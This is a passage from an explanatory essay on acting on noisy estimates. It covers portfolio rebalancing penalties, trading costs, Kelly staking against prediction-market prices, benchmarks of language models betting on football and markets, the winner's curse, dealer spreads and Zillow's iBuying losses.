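The fixed anchor can also reduce trading. Not trading is the cheapest choice in any one month, but an investor who moves slowly is still responding to old changes in the target months later. Han proves that, under conditions that usually hold at least roughly, the fixed anchor leads to smaller squared changes in the weights over the long run. The proof leaves out the trades investors need to make when price changes alter the weights.

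Han tested both anchors on 13 datasets, most of them covering 1951 to 2015, using 120-month windows and a trading cost of 30 basis points. Han gave all the portfolios the same estimated risk. The scores below use the *certainty equivalent*, the riskless return that an investor would consider as good as the portfolio's uncertain one. A score of 1 represents the best fixed portfolio an investor could have chosen with hindsight. Both methods in the table already allow for estimation error. Kan and Zhou's mixes the estimated Markowitz portfolio with the minimum-variance portfolio, while Tu and Zhou's mixes it with equal weights.

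| Method | No penalty | Penalty toward current portfolio | Penalty toward equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and Zhou, before costs | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Kan and Zhou, after costs | 0.241 | 0.386 | 0.597 |
| Tu and Zhou, before costs | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.797 |
| Tu and Zhou, after costs | 0.346 | 0.481 | 0.558 |

Penalizing departures from the current portfolio made almost no difference before costs, so nearly all of its benefit came from lower trading costs. Penalizing departures from equal weights helped both before and after costs. Equal weights alone scored 0.246 after costs, so the estimates still added a good deal.

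The evidence is weaker for other kinds of penalty and other assets. Han's penalty was quadratic, so the test provides little evidence about a no-trade region. Most of the datasets consisted of groups of stocks, for which equal weights spread the risk widely. Equal weights would be a poor anchor for a list containing one broad fund and 20 tiny companies. In simulations where the distribution of returns never changed, one of Han's methods did better with the current portfolio as its anchor once it had 120 months of data, but that version did much worse with real data.

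A test that starts from a sensible portfolio can also overstate how good an anchor the current portfolio is. Hautsch and Voigt started from equal weights, so their strongest penalties kept the investor close to the anchor Han recommends. The same penalty would protect someone much less if they started with most of their money in a former employer's shares.

An investor can combine the two corrections by first moving the estimated target toward a sensible fixed portfolio, to allow for estimation error, and then using a no-trade region based on the real trading cost. In Han's simulations, combining a fixed anchor with a penalty on distance from the current portfolio did slightly better than the fixed anchor alone, mainly when the estimates came from only 60 months of data.

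### A penalty in the calculation and a real cost

A real trading cost stops the same trades as an equal penalty in the portfolio calculation, but the investor also pays the real cost on every trade that goes ahead.

The difference is large in the earlier worked example, where the average option loses 0.5 and the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values. The table shows the average result per opportunity for a decision maker who acts whenever the estimate exceeds the friction and makes no other correction for error.

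| Friction | Penalty in the calculation | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.032 | −0.032 |
| 1 | 0.017 | −0.234 |
| 2 | 0.030 | −0.234 |
| 3 | 0.023 | −0.153 |
| 4 | 0.013 | −0.076 |

With a penalty of 2, the decision maker makes a small profit. A real cost of 2 leads to exactly the same choices but leaves the decision maker with seven times the original loss. The real cost would have to reach about 5, stopping more than 99% of actions, before the decision maker did better than with no friction.

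If the real cost is a tax, the government receives the money. With a tax of 2, the decision maker loses 0.234 per opportunity and the government collects 0.264, so together they gain 0.030. A tax could therefore improve the overall result while harming the people whose mistakes it prevents, unless they get the revenue back. If the friction is wasted time or paperwork, nobody receives anything from it.

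A real cost has the same weakness as a fixed margin, because a broker or tax authority usually can't tell whether a trade is based on careful research or a rumour.

### Whether real costs stop bad trades

Individual investors made many bad trades even when trading was expensive. In *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999), Odean studied 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Selling one stock and buying another cost an average of 5.9% in commissions and the spread between dealers' buying and selling prices. An investor who switched stocks for a higher return therefore needed the new stock to beat the old one by nearly 6 percentage points to break even.

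Over the following year, the stocks that investors bought returned 5.7% on average, and the ones they sold returned 9.0%. Switching therefore reduced returns by 3.3 percentage points before trading costs and about 9.2 after them. These averages count every trade equally. When Odean weighted trades by value, average commissions were 0.9% for purchases and 0.8% for sales, because large trades had lower percentage commissions.

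Some investors had good reasons to make trades that lowered their returns, such as needing cash or wanting less risk. Odean therefore looked separately at investors who sold an entire holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought stock in another company of similar or smaller size. The gap between the returns of the stocks sold and the stocks bought widened to 5.8 percentage points. The overall gap was almost the same after Odean subtracted the market's return, so poor market timing did not explain it either.

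Random estimation errors can't fully explain this result. If investors traded on pure noise, the stocks they bought and sold would do equally well on average before costs. Odean concludes that they must have been misreading useful information. A higher threshold works only if trades with larger apparent edges are better, but people who misread the evidence may be most confident about their worst trades.

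The study can't show how many bad trades the costs prevented, because brokerage records don't include trades that investors considered and rejected. The 5.9% cost may have stopped many worse trades, but it did not ensure that the remaining ones were profitable, or even harmless before costs.

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, examined 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. Bonaparte and Cooper (2010), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, point out that households had about the same returns before costs however often they traded, so active traders fell behind because they paid more in costs.

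Barber and Odean attribute the heavy trading to overconfidence, but Bonaparte and Cooper dispute this. Their disagreement matters less for the effect of friction than the equal returns before costs. If the extra trades added roughly nothing before costs, they lost about as much as they cost to make. Higher costs would have prevented some of these trades and increased the losses on the rest.

A commission cut or a new tax gives better evidence of how trading costs affect households than a comparison of active and inactive households does. It changes the cost for the same people, whereas active and inactive households also differ in wealth, goals and temperament. In October 2019, for example, several large US brokers stopped charging commissions on online stock trades.

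A rise in trading after a commission cut is not enough to show that the old commissions protected investors. Based on Odean's averages, a switch between stocks without commissions would have cost only about 0.9% from the spread, and the total loss per switch would have fallen from 9.2 to 4.2 percentage points. If the additional trades were as bad as the existing ones, investors as a group would have lost more only if they traded more than 2.2 times as much. If the additional trades neither gained nor lost money before costs, trading would have had to increase even more for their losses to grow.

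A fall in trading after a new tax is equally hard to interpret. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading in large Swedish companies moved to London. A tax can also stop useful trades, such as sales that reduce a dangerous concentration in one company. To find out whether a tax filters out mistaken trades, researchers need to follow the same investors across all markets. They then need to compare pre-cost returns on the kinds of trades that became rarer with those on the kinds that continued, and subtract the tax investors paid on the remaining trades.

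Investors can use the audit described earlier to check whether a stricter rule would improve their choices. They can skip its random acceptances, because public prices show how rejected switches would have turned out. Even if the switches with the largest predicted gains do no better than the others, a wider no-trade region will still save on commissions.

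## Betting against a market price

The price in a prediction market is an estimate that bettors can compare with their own before acting. A contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 50%. A bettor who puts the probability at 62% has either found an underpriced contract or made a mistake. The gap between the two estimates is evidence of a mistake, so the bettor should account for it before deciding whether to bet and how much.

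### Blending the two probabilities

Write p for the bettor's probability and q for the market's. A simple way to combine them is the weighted average wp + (1 − w)q. The essay *Never Go Full Kelly* derives the weight for independent, normally distributed errors:

w = (variance of the market's error) / (variance of the market's error + variance of the bettor's error).

Suppose the market's errors have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and the bettor's have one of 8. Then w is 16/80, or 0.2, so the adjusted estimate keeps only a fifth of the gap between the bettor's estimate and the market price, and the bettor's 62% becomes 52.4%. This is shrinkage toward the market price instead of the pool average.

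Bettors can estimate w from past bets by measuring how much results changed with the gap. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bill Benter combined a statistical model's probabilities with the public's odds in this way when betting on Hong Kong horse races. The odds supplied information the model lacked.

A weighted average can be wrong if the two sides hold separate evidence for the same conclusion. In the essay's example, a bloody sock suggests a 40% chance that Bob is the killer, and a conversation that Alice overheard suggests 20%. Someone who knew about both might reasonably estimate more than 40%. But a price doesn't show the evidence behind it, so a bettor can rarely tell whether the market's evidence is separate from their own.

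### How fees create a minimum edge

On Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, the fee for an order that trades immediately is 7% × price × (1 − price) (Arora and Malpani, 2026, *PredictionMarketBench*). At a price of 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents, so the break-even probability is 51.75%. The bettor's own estimate of 62% gives an apparent edge of 10.25 percentage points, while the blended estimate of 52.4% gives an edge of 0.65 points.

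Blending leaves only a fifth of the gap between the bettor's estimate and the market price, so the gap must exceed 1.75/0.2, or 8.75 points, to cover the fee. At a price of 50 cents, the bettor should buy only if their own estimate is above 58.75%. The margin formula gives the same answer. The average contract is worth 1.75 cents less than it costs, and the bettor's error variance is four times the market's, so the required margin is 1.75 × 4 = 7 points above the break-even of 51.75%.

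A bettor who posts an offer and waits for someone to take it pays only a quarter of the fee, which would cut the minimum gap to about 2.2 points. But this calculation doesn't include the risk from better-informed traders, who can choose which offers to take.

### The Kelly stake when the probability is an estimate

The Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so its long-run growth rate. If a $1 contract costs c including fees, the best share of wealth to stake is

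(p − c) / (1 − c).

At 62% the formula recommends 21.2% of the bettor's wealth, and at the blended 52.4% only 1.35%.

Overestimating an edge is costly because bettors stake more when they think their edge is larger. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) analyses bets at even odds with a true probability of 0.5 + δ, where δ is small. Staking a fraction a of wealth gives a growth rate of about 2aδ − a²/2, which is highest when a = 2δ. Staking half that amount gives three-quarters of the maximum growth rate, while staking double gives none and staking more than double shrinks the bankroll over time. A Kelly bettor who estimates an edge at more than twice its true size therefore loses money in the long run, even though the bet is favourable.

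Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that bettors who estimate the probability should reduce the stake. The even-odds case shows why. Suppose the bettor estimates the edge as δ + ε, where the error ε averages zero and has variance σ². The bettor stakes a fraction k of the Kelly amount, and takes the other side if the estimated edge is negative. Averaged over the errors, the growth rate is

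4kδ² − 2k²(δ² + σ²),

which is highest when

k = δ² / (δ² + σ²).

Morse's *Fractional Kelly* reproduces Baker and McHale's calculation for a bet at even odds with a true probability of 70%. The best stake is about half the Kelly amount when the probability estimate has a standard error of 20 percentage points, and nearly the full amount when the standard error is 5 points. Baker and McHale also found that reduced stakes beat ordinary Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data. In Metel's *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017), the method with the highest returns guarded against errors in the probabilities and wagered much less than standard Kelly betting.

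The formula for k requires the true edge, which the bettor doesn't know. Using the estimated edge instead gives too large a stake, because bettors are more likely to bet when they have overestimated their edge. In the example, a gap of 12 points and a standard error of 8 give k = 0.69, but the market's record justified a weight of only 0.2.

A commenter on *Never Go Full Kelly* objects that a bettor with well-calibrated probabilities should stake the full Kelly amount however uncertain they are. Expected log wealth depends only on the average of the probabilities the bettor considers possible, not on their spread. The objection holds when the probability already allows for estimation error. Baker and McHale fix the true probability and average over the estimates a bettor might have made, so their result applies to raw estimates. Shrinking both the probability and the stake would correct for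 the same error twice, and staking a fifth of the Kelly amount on the blended 52.4% would earn only 36% of the available growth. Some people still stake less because they dislike large swings in wealth.

### A minimum edge or a smaller stake

Staking a fraction w of the Kelly amount on the raw probability is exactly the same as staking the full Kelly amount on the blended probability only when there are no fees. In the example, which has fees, a fifth of the raw Kelly stake is 4.2% of wealth, three times the right amount of 1.35%. If 52.4% is the true probability, a hundred bets at 4.2% would typically shrink the bankroll by 3%, while a hundred at 1.35% would raise it by 0.8%. A hundred bets at the full raw stake of 21.2% would typically lose 85% of the bankroll.

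The next table covers a range of opportunities instead of a single bet. Each contract costs 50 cents plus the fee, the bettor can take either side, and errors have the standard deviations given above. The last column is the typical change in the bankroll after 100 opportunities, including those the bettor passes up.

| Rule | Share bet on | Average stake | Change in bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly on own probability | 84% | 13.5% | −66% |
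| The same, with a minimum gap of 8.75 points | 33% | 24.3% | −59% |
| One-fifth Kelly on own probability | 84% | 2.7% | −1.6% |
| The same, with a minimum gap of 8.75 points | 33% | 4.9% | −0.3% |
| Full Kelly on the blended probability | 33% | 2.0% | +1.0% |

A minimum edge alone hardly helps the full Kelly bettor, because it removes the smallest bets and leaves the ones with the most exaggerated stakes. Cutting the stake prevents most of the damage, but the bettor still pays fees on many bets that aren't worth making. Only blending the bettor's estimate with the market price corrects both the stakes and the choice of bets, and even then the gain is small.

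The minimum edge matters more to someone who stakes the same amount every time. Betting on every apparent edge would lose about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, and requiring an apparent edge of at least 8.75 points would turn that loss into a profit of 1.8 cents.

### Minimum edges in football betting

Researchers have long tested football models against bookmakers' odds. Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, fitted a model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995 and reported a positive return from using it to bet. *Forecasting football results and the efficiency of fixed-odds betting* (2004) used ten years of English results, and choosing end-of-season bets with a favourable expected return appeared to be profitable.

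A strategy can be profitable even if returns don't keep rising with the apparent edge, and one later test found that they didn't. Milliner, White and Webber modelled bookmakers' odds on away wins and examined where the actual odds differed from the model's. Contrary to earlier research, their rule excludes the matches with the largest discrepancies. Occasional large errors in a model would produce this pattern, as would information that the bookmaker has but the model leaves out.

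More recent evidence supports some filtering but doesn't settle how much. Allerød and Bargisen's master's thesis, *Machine Learning in Football Betting* (2025), tested a model on the Betfair exchange across Europe's top five leagues. Betting without filters lost money, and simple rules for excluding bets improved the results. Grady and colleagues ran a Dixon-Coles model through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, and it lost 15.4% over 249 bets. A person with two years' experience of football modelling gained 5.1% over 39 bets, after testing about 260 predictive features and keeping fewer than ten. By that person's own probabilities, the strategy still had a 38% chance of losing money over the season.

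### AI agents against the odds

In 2026 several groups had language models bet real or simulated money. Most of the models tested were older or smaller than the best available at the end of that year, so their losses, described below, don't show a lasting limit on AI.

Grady and colleagues' KellyBench, published in April 2026, simulates that same Premier League season. The models received historical data, built their own forecasting programs and bet on each day's matches. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. Each model played the season five times. The last column shows how much worse the model's probabilities were than the market's on the bets it placed, measured by *log loss*. This penalty rises as a forecaster gives less probability to what happens.

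| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

At fair odds, a Kelly bettor spreads the whole bankroll across the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, and their expected growth rate equals the market's expected log loss minus their own. All five models had a higher log loss than the market, so someone betting this way with any of them would have expected to lose money even without the bookmaker's margin. Smaller stakes could slow the losses, but a profit would require finding a subset of bets where the model's probabilities were more accurate than the market's.

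The usual rules give little protection against a large error, as Claude Opus 4.6's first bet in one run shows. Its program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds implied 12.5%, so the expected profit appeared to be 220% of the stake. The bet would have passed any ordinary minimum edge, and a quarter of the Kelly stake was still nearly 8% of the bankroll. Blending the two probabilities with a weight of 0.2 on the program's estimate would have left an apparent profit of 40%. Only a weight below about 0.025 would have rejected the bet. Burnley lost, and Opus then rebuilt its program to shrink its probabilities toward the bookmaker's odds. It nearly broke even over the season, although one run can't show how much the change helped.

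A model also has to follow a correct rule once it has one. Kimi K2.5 wrote a working function for fractional Kelly stakes, never used it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one match. One GPT-5.4 run calculated that its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. The benchmark required at least one bet per matchday, so this was as close as the model could get to not betting.

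Live markets gave similar results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The six included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, another prediction market, the same models lost an average of 1.1% from 9 February onward. They could search all of Polymarket, but on Kalshi they chose from a fixed list. Being free to skip more markets may have helped, but the period was also shorter and the contracts were different.

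Frequent trading can make a weak forecaster look worse than a random one. In Arora and Malpani's replay of four Kalshi events from January 2026, a small 2025 model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost $110.62, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. But the model bought 25 times as many contracts, and it lost about 5 cents per contract, compared with 6 cents for the random trader.

### Five rules applied to the same forecasts

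These tests measure the quality of the forecasts and the betting rule together. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) separates the two by replaying 59 archived decisions by Raven-Agent, the researchers' own Polymarket trading system, keeping the forecasts and prices fixed and changing only the betting rule. The study could price 58 of the decisions.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% confidence interval |
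|---|---|---|---|
| Every apparent edge, $10 each | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Every apparent edge, stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| Minimum edge of five points, $10 each | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

Requiring a minimum edge barely changed the return, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The totals imply that the ten excluded trades lost about 17% of their stakes, while the 48 remaining trades lost about 9%. Trades with tiny apparent edges therefore did poorly, but those with the largest edges must have done much worse, because weighting stakes by the edge increased the loss fivefold. A minimum edge does not protect against errors in those trades, because it excludes only trades with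 small apparent edges.

One archived trade suggests that such errors can come from outdated information. On 20 March 2026, Polymarket put the chance that crude oil would settle at $100 or more by the end of the month at 65.4%. Raven-Agent estimated 18%, partly because its information described oil as being just above $70. Traders were unlikely to give a rise of around 40% in 11 days a 65% chance, so the price strongly suggested that this information was out of date. The system instead treated the 47-point gap as an edge and proposed staking 18% of the bankroll, even after cutting the Kelly stake to a quarter.

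Raven-Agent's filters rejected trades for reasons other than a small edge, such as stale market data, low confidence, thin trading or too much money already staked on one event. With equal stakes, the trades that passed still lost 4.7%. With Kelly stakes, the same trades gained 15.9%. Unlike stakes proportional to the edge, Kelly stakes put more money on expensive contracts than on cheap ones with the same edge. This may have helped, because a contract is expensive when other traders also think it is likely to pay out.

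Forty-two trades are too few to show that the full set of rules works. The return stays between 12.7% and 19.0% whichever single trade Wang and colleagues leave out. But they computed the confidence intervals by resampling the trades as if they were independent, and several contracts on the price of oil or Bitcoin can win or lose together. The replay also valued unfinished bets at their market price.

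Adding 90 trades from an earlier version of the system gave a return of 5.9% with equal stakes (interval −4.5% to +16.1%). This larger sample can't be used to test the filters, because the earlier archive doesn't include the trades they rejected. It also doesn't test the quarter-Kelly stakes, which produced the profit in the first sample.

More accurate forecasts do not always earn more money. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training a model to predict more accurately lowered its trading returns, and the study's most accurate agent lost 14.8%. A model can become more accurate by agreeing with the market on easy questions, but it can make money only on questions where it disagrees with the market.

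### Betting against the favourite

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four newer models on matches that no model could have seen in training. The models gave probabilities before each of the 104 matches and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. The last two columns cover bets on any result other than the one with the highest market probability.

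| Model | Bets | Overall return | Share against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |

The abstract states that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models, but the paper's results show a gain for Grok. Grok made only five such bets, too few to mean much. The other three models' losses fit the usual warning about disagreeing with a price, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. In this tournament, favourites won more often than the odds implied, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%. Even a bettor with sensible reasons for backing outsiders would therefore probably have lost money.

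A bet's apparent edge is the gap between the model's probability and the market's, and it can be large or small for outsiders and favourites alike. An outsider with a 30% chance is a good bet at odds that imply 20%, even though it will probably lose, and a favourite is a bad bet if the odds overstate its chance. A minimum-edge test would group bets by that gap, whichever team the model backed.

The models' probabilities were almost as accurate as the market's, and they agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their returns differed because they turned those probabilities into bets in different ways. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but often bet against it, and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Gemini staked more when it was more confident, but its average stake was still $84 out of a possible $100.

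### Stock trading without an informative estimate

No threshold helps when higher estimates don't go with better trades. That seems to have been the case for the stock-trading agents in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026), which ran six models through replays of the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The models were small or mid-size, not flagships, and included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

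In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant *alpha*, the return left over after accounting for exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. The agents' trades did about as well as random trades in the same sector on the same day. The five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with positive news, but the news score was almost uncorrelated (0.004) with the following week's return relative to the market. Requiring a higher news score before buying would have reduced trading without selecting better stocks.

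A faulty test can make a useless rule look as if it has a large edge. One simple strategy bought stocks after good headlines and sold them short after bad ones. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let it trade at the closing price on news published that evening. When the test used publication times and the strategy traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The strategy would have passed a minimum edge requirement of 0.1% or 0.2% in the faulty test.

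The agents followed simple instructions about risk. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets lowered the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points and its largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. The rule reduced the amount at stake but didn't improve the choice of stocks, much as a smaller Kelly fraction limits the damage from a bad forecast without improving the forecast.

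## When other parties select your errors

The margins so far assume that only the decision maker's own rule determines which estimates lead to action. In an auction, a market or a group, the outcome also depends on other people, who have their own information. A company wins an oil lease only if its rivals bid less, and a dealer buys a share only if its owner accepts the dealer's price. The decision maker's expected gain then depends on the option's value given that the others made those choices. This value can be far below the estimate even when the average option breaks even and the earlier formula therefore gives a margin of zero.

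### Bidding against rivals

The oil company Arco once won every lease it bid on in a sale, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, were assigned to prevent a repeat. Their 1971 paper, *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, introduced the term **winner's curse** for the highest bidder's tendency to have overestimated the prize. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their explanation and proves it more generally. A company tends to win more of the tracts it has overvalued than of those it has undervalued, so even unbiased estimates are too high on average for the tracts it wins.

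Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay* reports that in an early sale of leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The three engineers found that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five leases. The winners paid more than they needed to, but the leases may still have been worth the price.

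A jar of coins gives a cleaner test, because the seller can count the money. Thaler (1988) predicts that if a teacher auctions such a jar to a class, the average bid will be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it. The typical bidder's caution doesn't protect the winner, because the auction selects the highest bid.

Suppose several companies submit sealed bids for one tract, and the highest bidder pays its bid. Each company knows only its own estimate, and the estimates' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million. A company that could buy the tract at a fixed price, with no rivals, would need no margin. In an auction, it must deduct the average error in the highest estimate to break even, and more to make a profit.

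The table shows the best discount when every company uses the same one, in millions of dollars.

| Companies | Winner's average overestimate | Best discount from own estimate | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 20.2 | 1.5 |

At the best discount, no company can gain by changing its own bid. Bidding a dollar less saves a dollar if the company still wins, but the company also loses some auctions it would have won. If errors are normally distributed, these effects balance when the discount equals the average of M² divided by the average of M, where M is the winner's error.

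With more rivals, a company needs to deduct more for overestimation but can deduct less for profit. The total discount therefore falls slightly between two and four companies and then rises. A fixed deduction doesn't adjust for the number of rivals. If every company deducted $12 million, the winner would earn an average of $6.4 million against one rival and lose an average of $3.4 million against nine.

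Some companies do seem to adjust. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* compared two offshore lease sales. In one, where the tracts' value was very uncertain, individual companies bid less when a tract attracted more bidders. This pattern did not appear in the other sale, where companies had bid before and already owned closely related tracts. This fits the example, in which halving the errors would halve every discount.

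Caution can also prevent useful sales. In *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) studied companies that are legally allowed to agree to bid together, and showed that fear of the winner's curse can stop them from bidding even when a trade would be worthwhile.

### Quoting a price to people who may know more

A dealer who offers to buy and sell at posted prices faces a similar problem without an auction. **Adverse selection** is the loss a party suffers when better-informed parties choose which of its offers to accept. In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed that it can explain the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices.

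Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. Of every 100 people who approach the dealer, 20 know which it is. The other 80 trade for reasons of their own, and half of them want to buy. If the share is worth $100, then 60 people want to buy, namely the 20 who know and 40 of the others. If it is worthless, only 40 do. A request to buy therefore raises the probability that the share is worth $100 to

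60 / (60 + 40) = 60%.

The dealer has to charge $60 to break even and, by the same reasoning, can pay no more than $40. If a fraction α of traders are informed, the two prices are 50(1 + α) and 50(1 − α), and the spread is 100α.

The dealer's estimate of $50 is unbiased, and a lone decision maker with that estimate would need no margin. The dealer needs a $10 margin on each side because informed traders buy only when $50 is too low and sell only when it is too high. At a price of $60, the dealer gains an average of $10 on each sale to an uninformed buyer and loses $40 on each sale to an informed one. The dealer also learns from each order. After a customer buys, the dealer raises the estimate to $60 and changes the quotes to $50 and about $69.

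A bettor who posts an offer on Kalshi is in the dealer's position. At a price of 50 cents, waiting for someone to accept the offer saves about 1.3 cents per contract in fees. If trading against better-informed people costs the bettor more than that, it is cheaper to accept an existing offer and pay the full fee.

Widening the spread can make the problem worse because it drives away uninformed traders. Suppose half of the 80 uninformed traders would pay up to $15 to trade immediately, and the other half only $8. With a margin of $10, the second half leave. Informed traders now make up 20 of the remaining 60, so the break-even margin rises to $16.67, and the rest of the uninformed traders leave too. No margin lets this dealer stay in business, but better information about the share's value might.

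### When nobody has another reason to trade

Dealers survive because some customers have reasons to trade that don't depend on private information. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that without such customers, private information alone gives people no reason to trade. Their *no-trade theorem* makes four assumptions:

- Before the private information arrives, no further trade could benefit everyone. People have already bought the insurance they want, for example.
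- Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to interpret information. They may disagree about how likely an event is, but not about how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen.
- It is *common knowledge* that the trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, no trade takes place.

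Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann would bet that an event happens, and Ben would bet that it doesn't. The evidence takes one of five forms.

| Evidence | Probability | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann can tell only whether the evidence is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Ben only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. If it is 3, Ann puts the chance of the event at two-thirds and Ben puts it at one-third, so both expect to profit.

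But Ben would refuse if he saw 1, because the event is then very likely. If Ann knows that the evidence is 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, it must be 2, which is bad for her, so she should refuse. Similarly, Ann would refuse if she saw 5, so Ben should refuse if he knows that it is 4 or 5. If Ann knows that it is 3 or 4 and Ben accepts, it must be 3, and her chance of winning is only 50%. Ben can work out the same thing, and neither has an edge.

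Real markets regularly violate the theorem's assumptions. For example, households sell shares to pay for a roof, and traders overrate their own research. The theorem is still useful to anyone who estimates a large edge in a trade that someone else has offered. If the other side has no need for cash, insurance or speed, and is not obviously mistaken, the offer is evidence against the estimate.

### Buying homes by algorithm

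People who sell their homes often need to sell quickly. *iBuyers* are companies that use software to value a home, make a cash offer within hours and later resell the property. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that a listed home took about 90 days to sell in the markets where iBuyers operate. Owners who sold to an iBuyer received about 3.6% (roughly $9,000) less than similar homes sold for. The iBuyers earned a gross spread of about 5%.

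A seller knows things that an iBuyer's pricing software doesn't take into account, such as how badly the neighbours maintain their house. iBuyers behaved as if this worried them. In the cities where they operated, they bought nothing in the quarter of the market that is hardest to price from recorded features. Among the homes they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price ones.

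Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market and fitted it to data. In the model, iBuyers' market share would fall from about 5% to just above 1% if they could not tell sound homes from ones needing repairs. Less accurate valuations force iBuyers to offer less, so more owners of sound homes refuse, through the same mechanism that drove out the dealer's customers.

A very fast market has a similar effect. If an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days, the owner of a sound home has little reason to accept a discount for speed. In the model, iBuyers' market share then drops close to zero, and about 80% of the homes they judge sound and buy are low quality.

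Zillow, a property website that had become one of the main iBuyers, left the business in November 2021. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to receive. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices.

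Barton's explanation is forecast error, which is different from adverse selection. If Zillow's forecast for the whole market was too high, it also overvalued the homes whose owners rejected its offers. If sellers were instead exploiting errors in individual valuations, the valuations may have been right on average across all offers and too high only for the homes Zillow bought. Comparing Zillow's valuations with the later sale prices of the homes it failed to buy would help to distinguish the two explanations, but its announcement contains no such comparison.

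The circumstances suggest that adverse selection contributed to Zillow's losses. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Home prices were also rising in most markets, which should have produced gains for a company holding thousands of homes. Buchak and colleagues argue that iBuyers should have shrunk in these conditions, but they decline to speculate about why Zillow kept expanding. Other iBuyers appear to have bought less in late 2021. Forecast error probably mattered too, since buying three times as many homes as it sold left Zillow heavily exposed to any change in prices. Buchak and colleagues' model can't divide the losses between the two causes.

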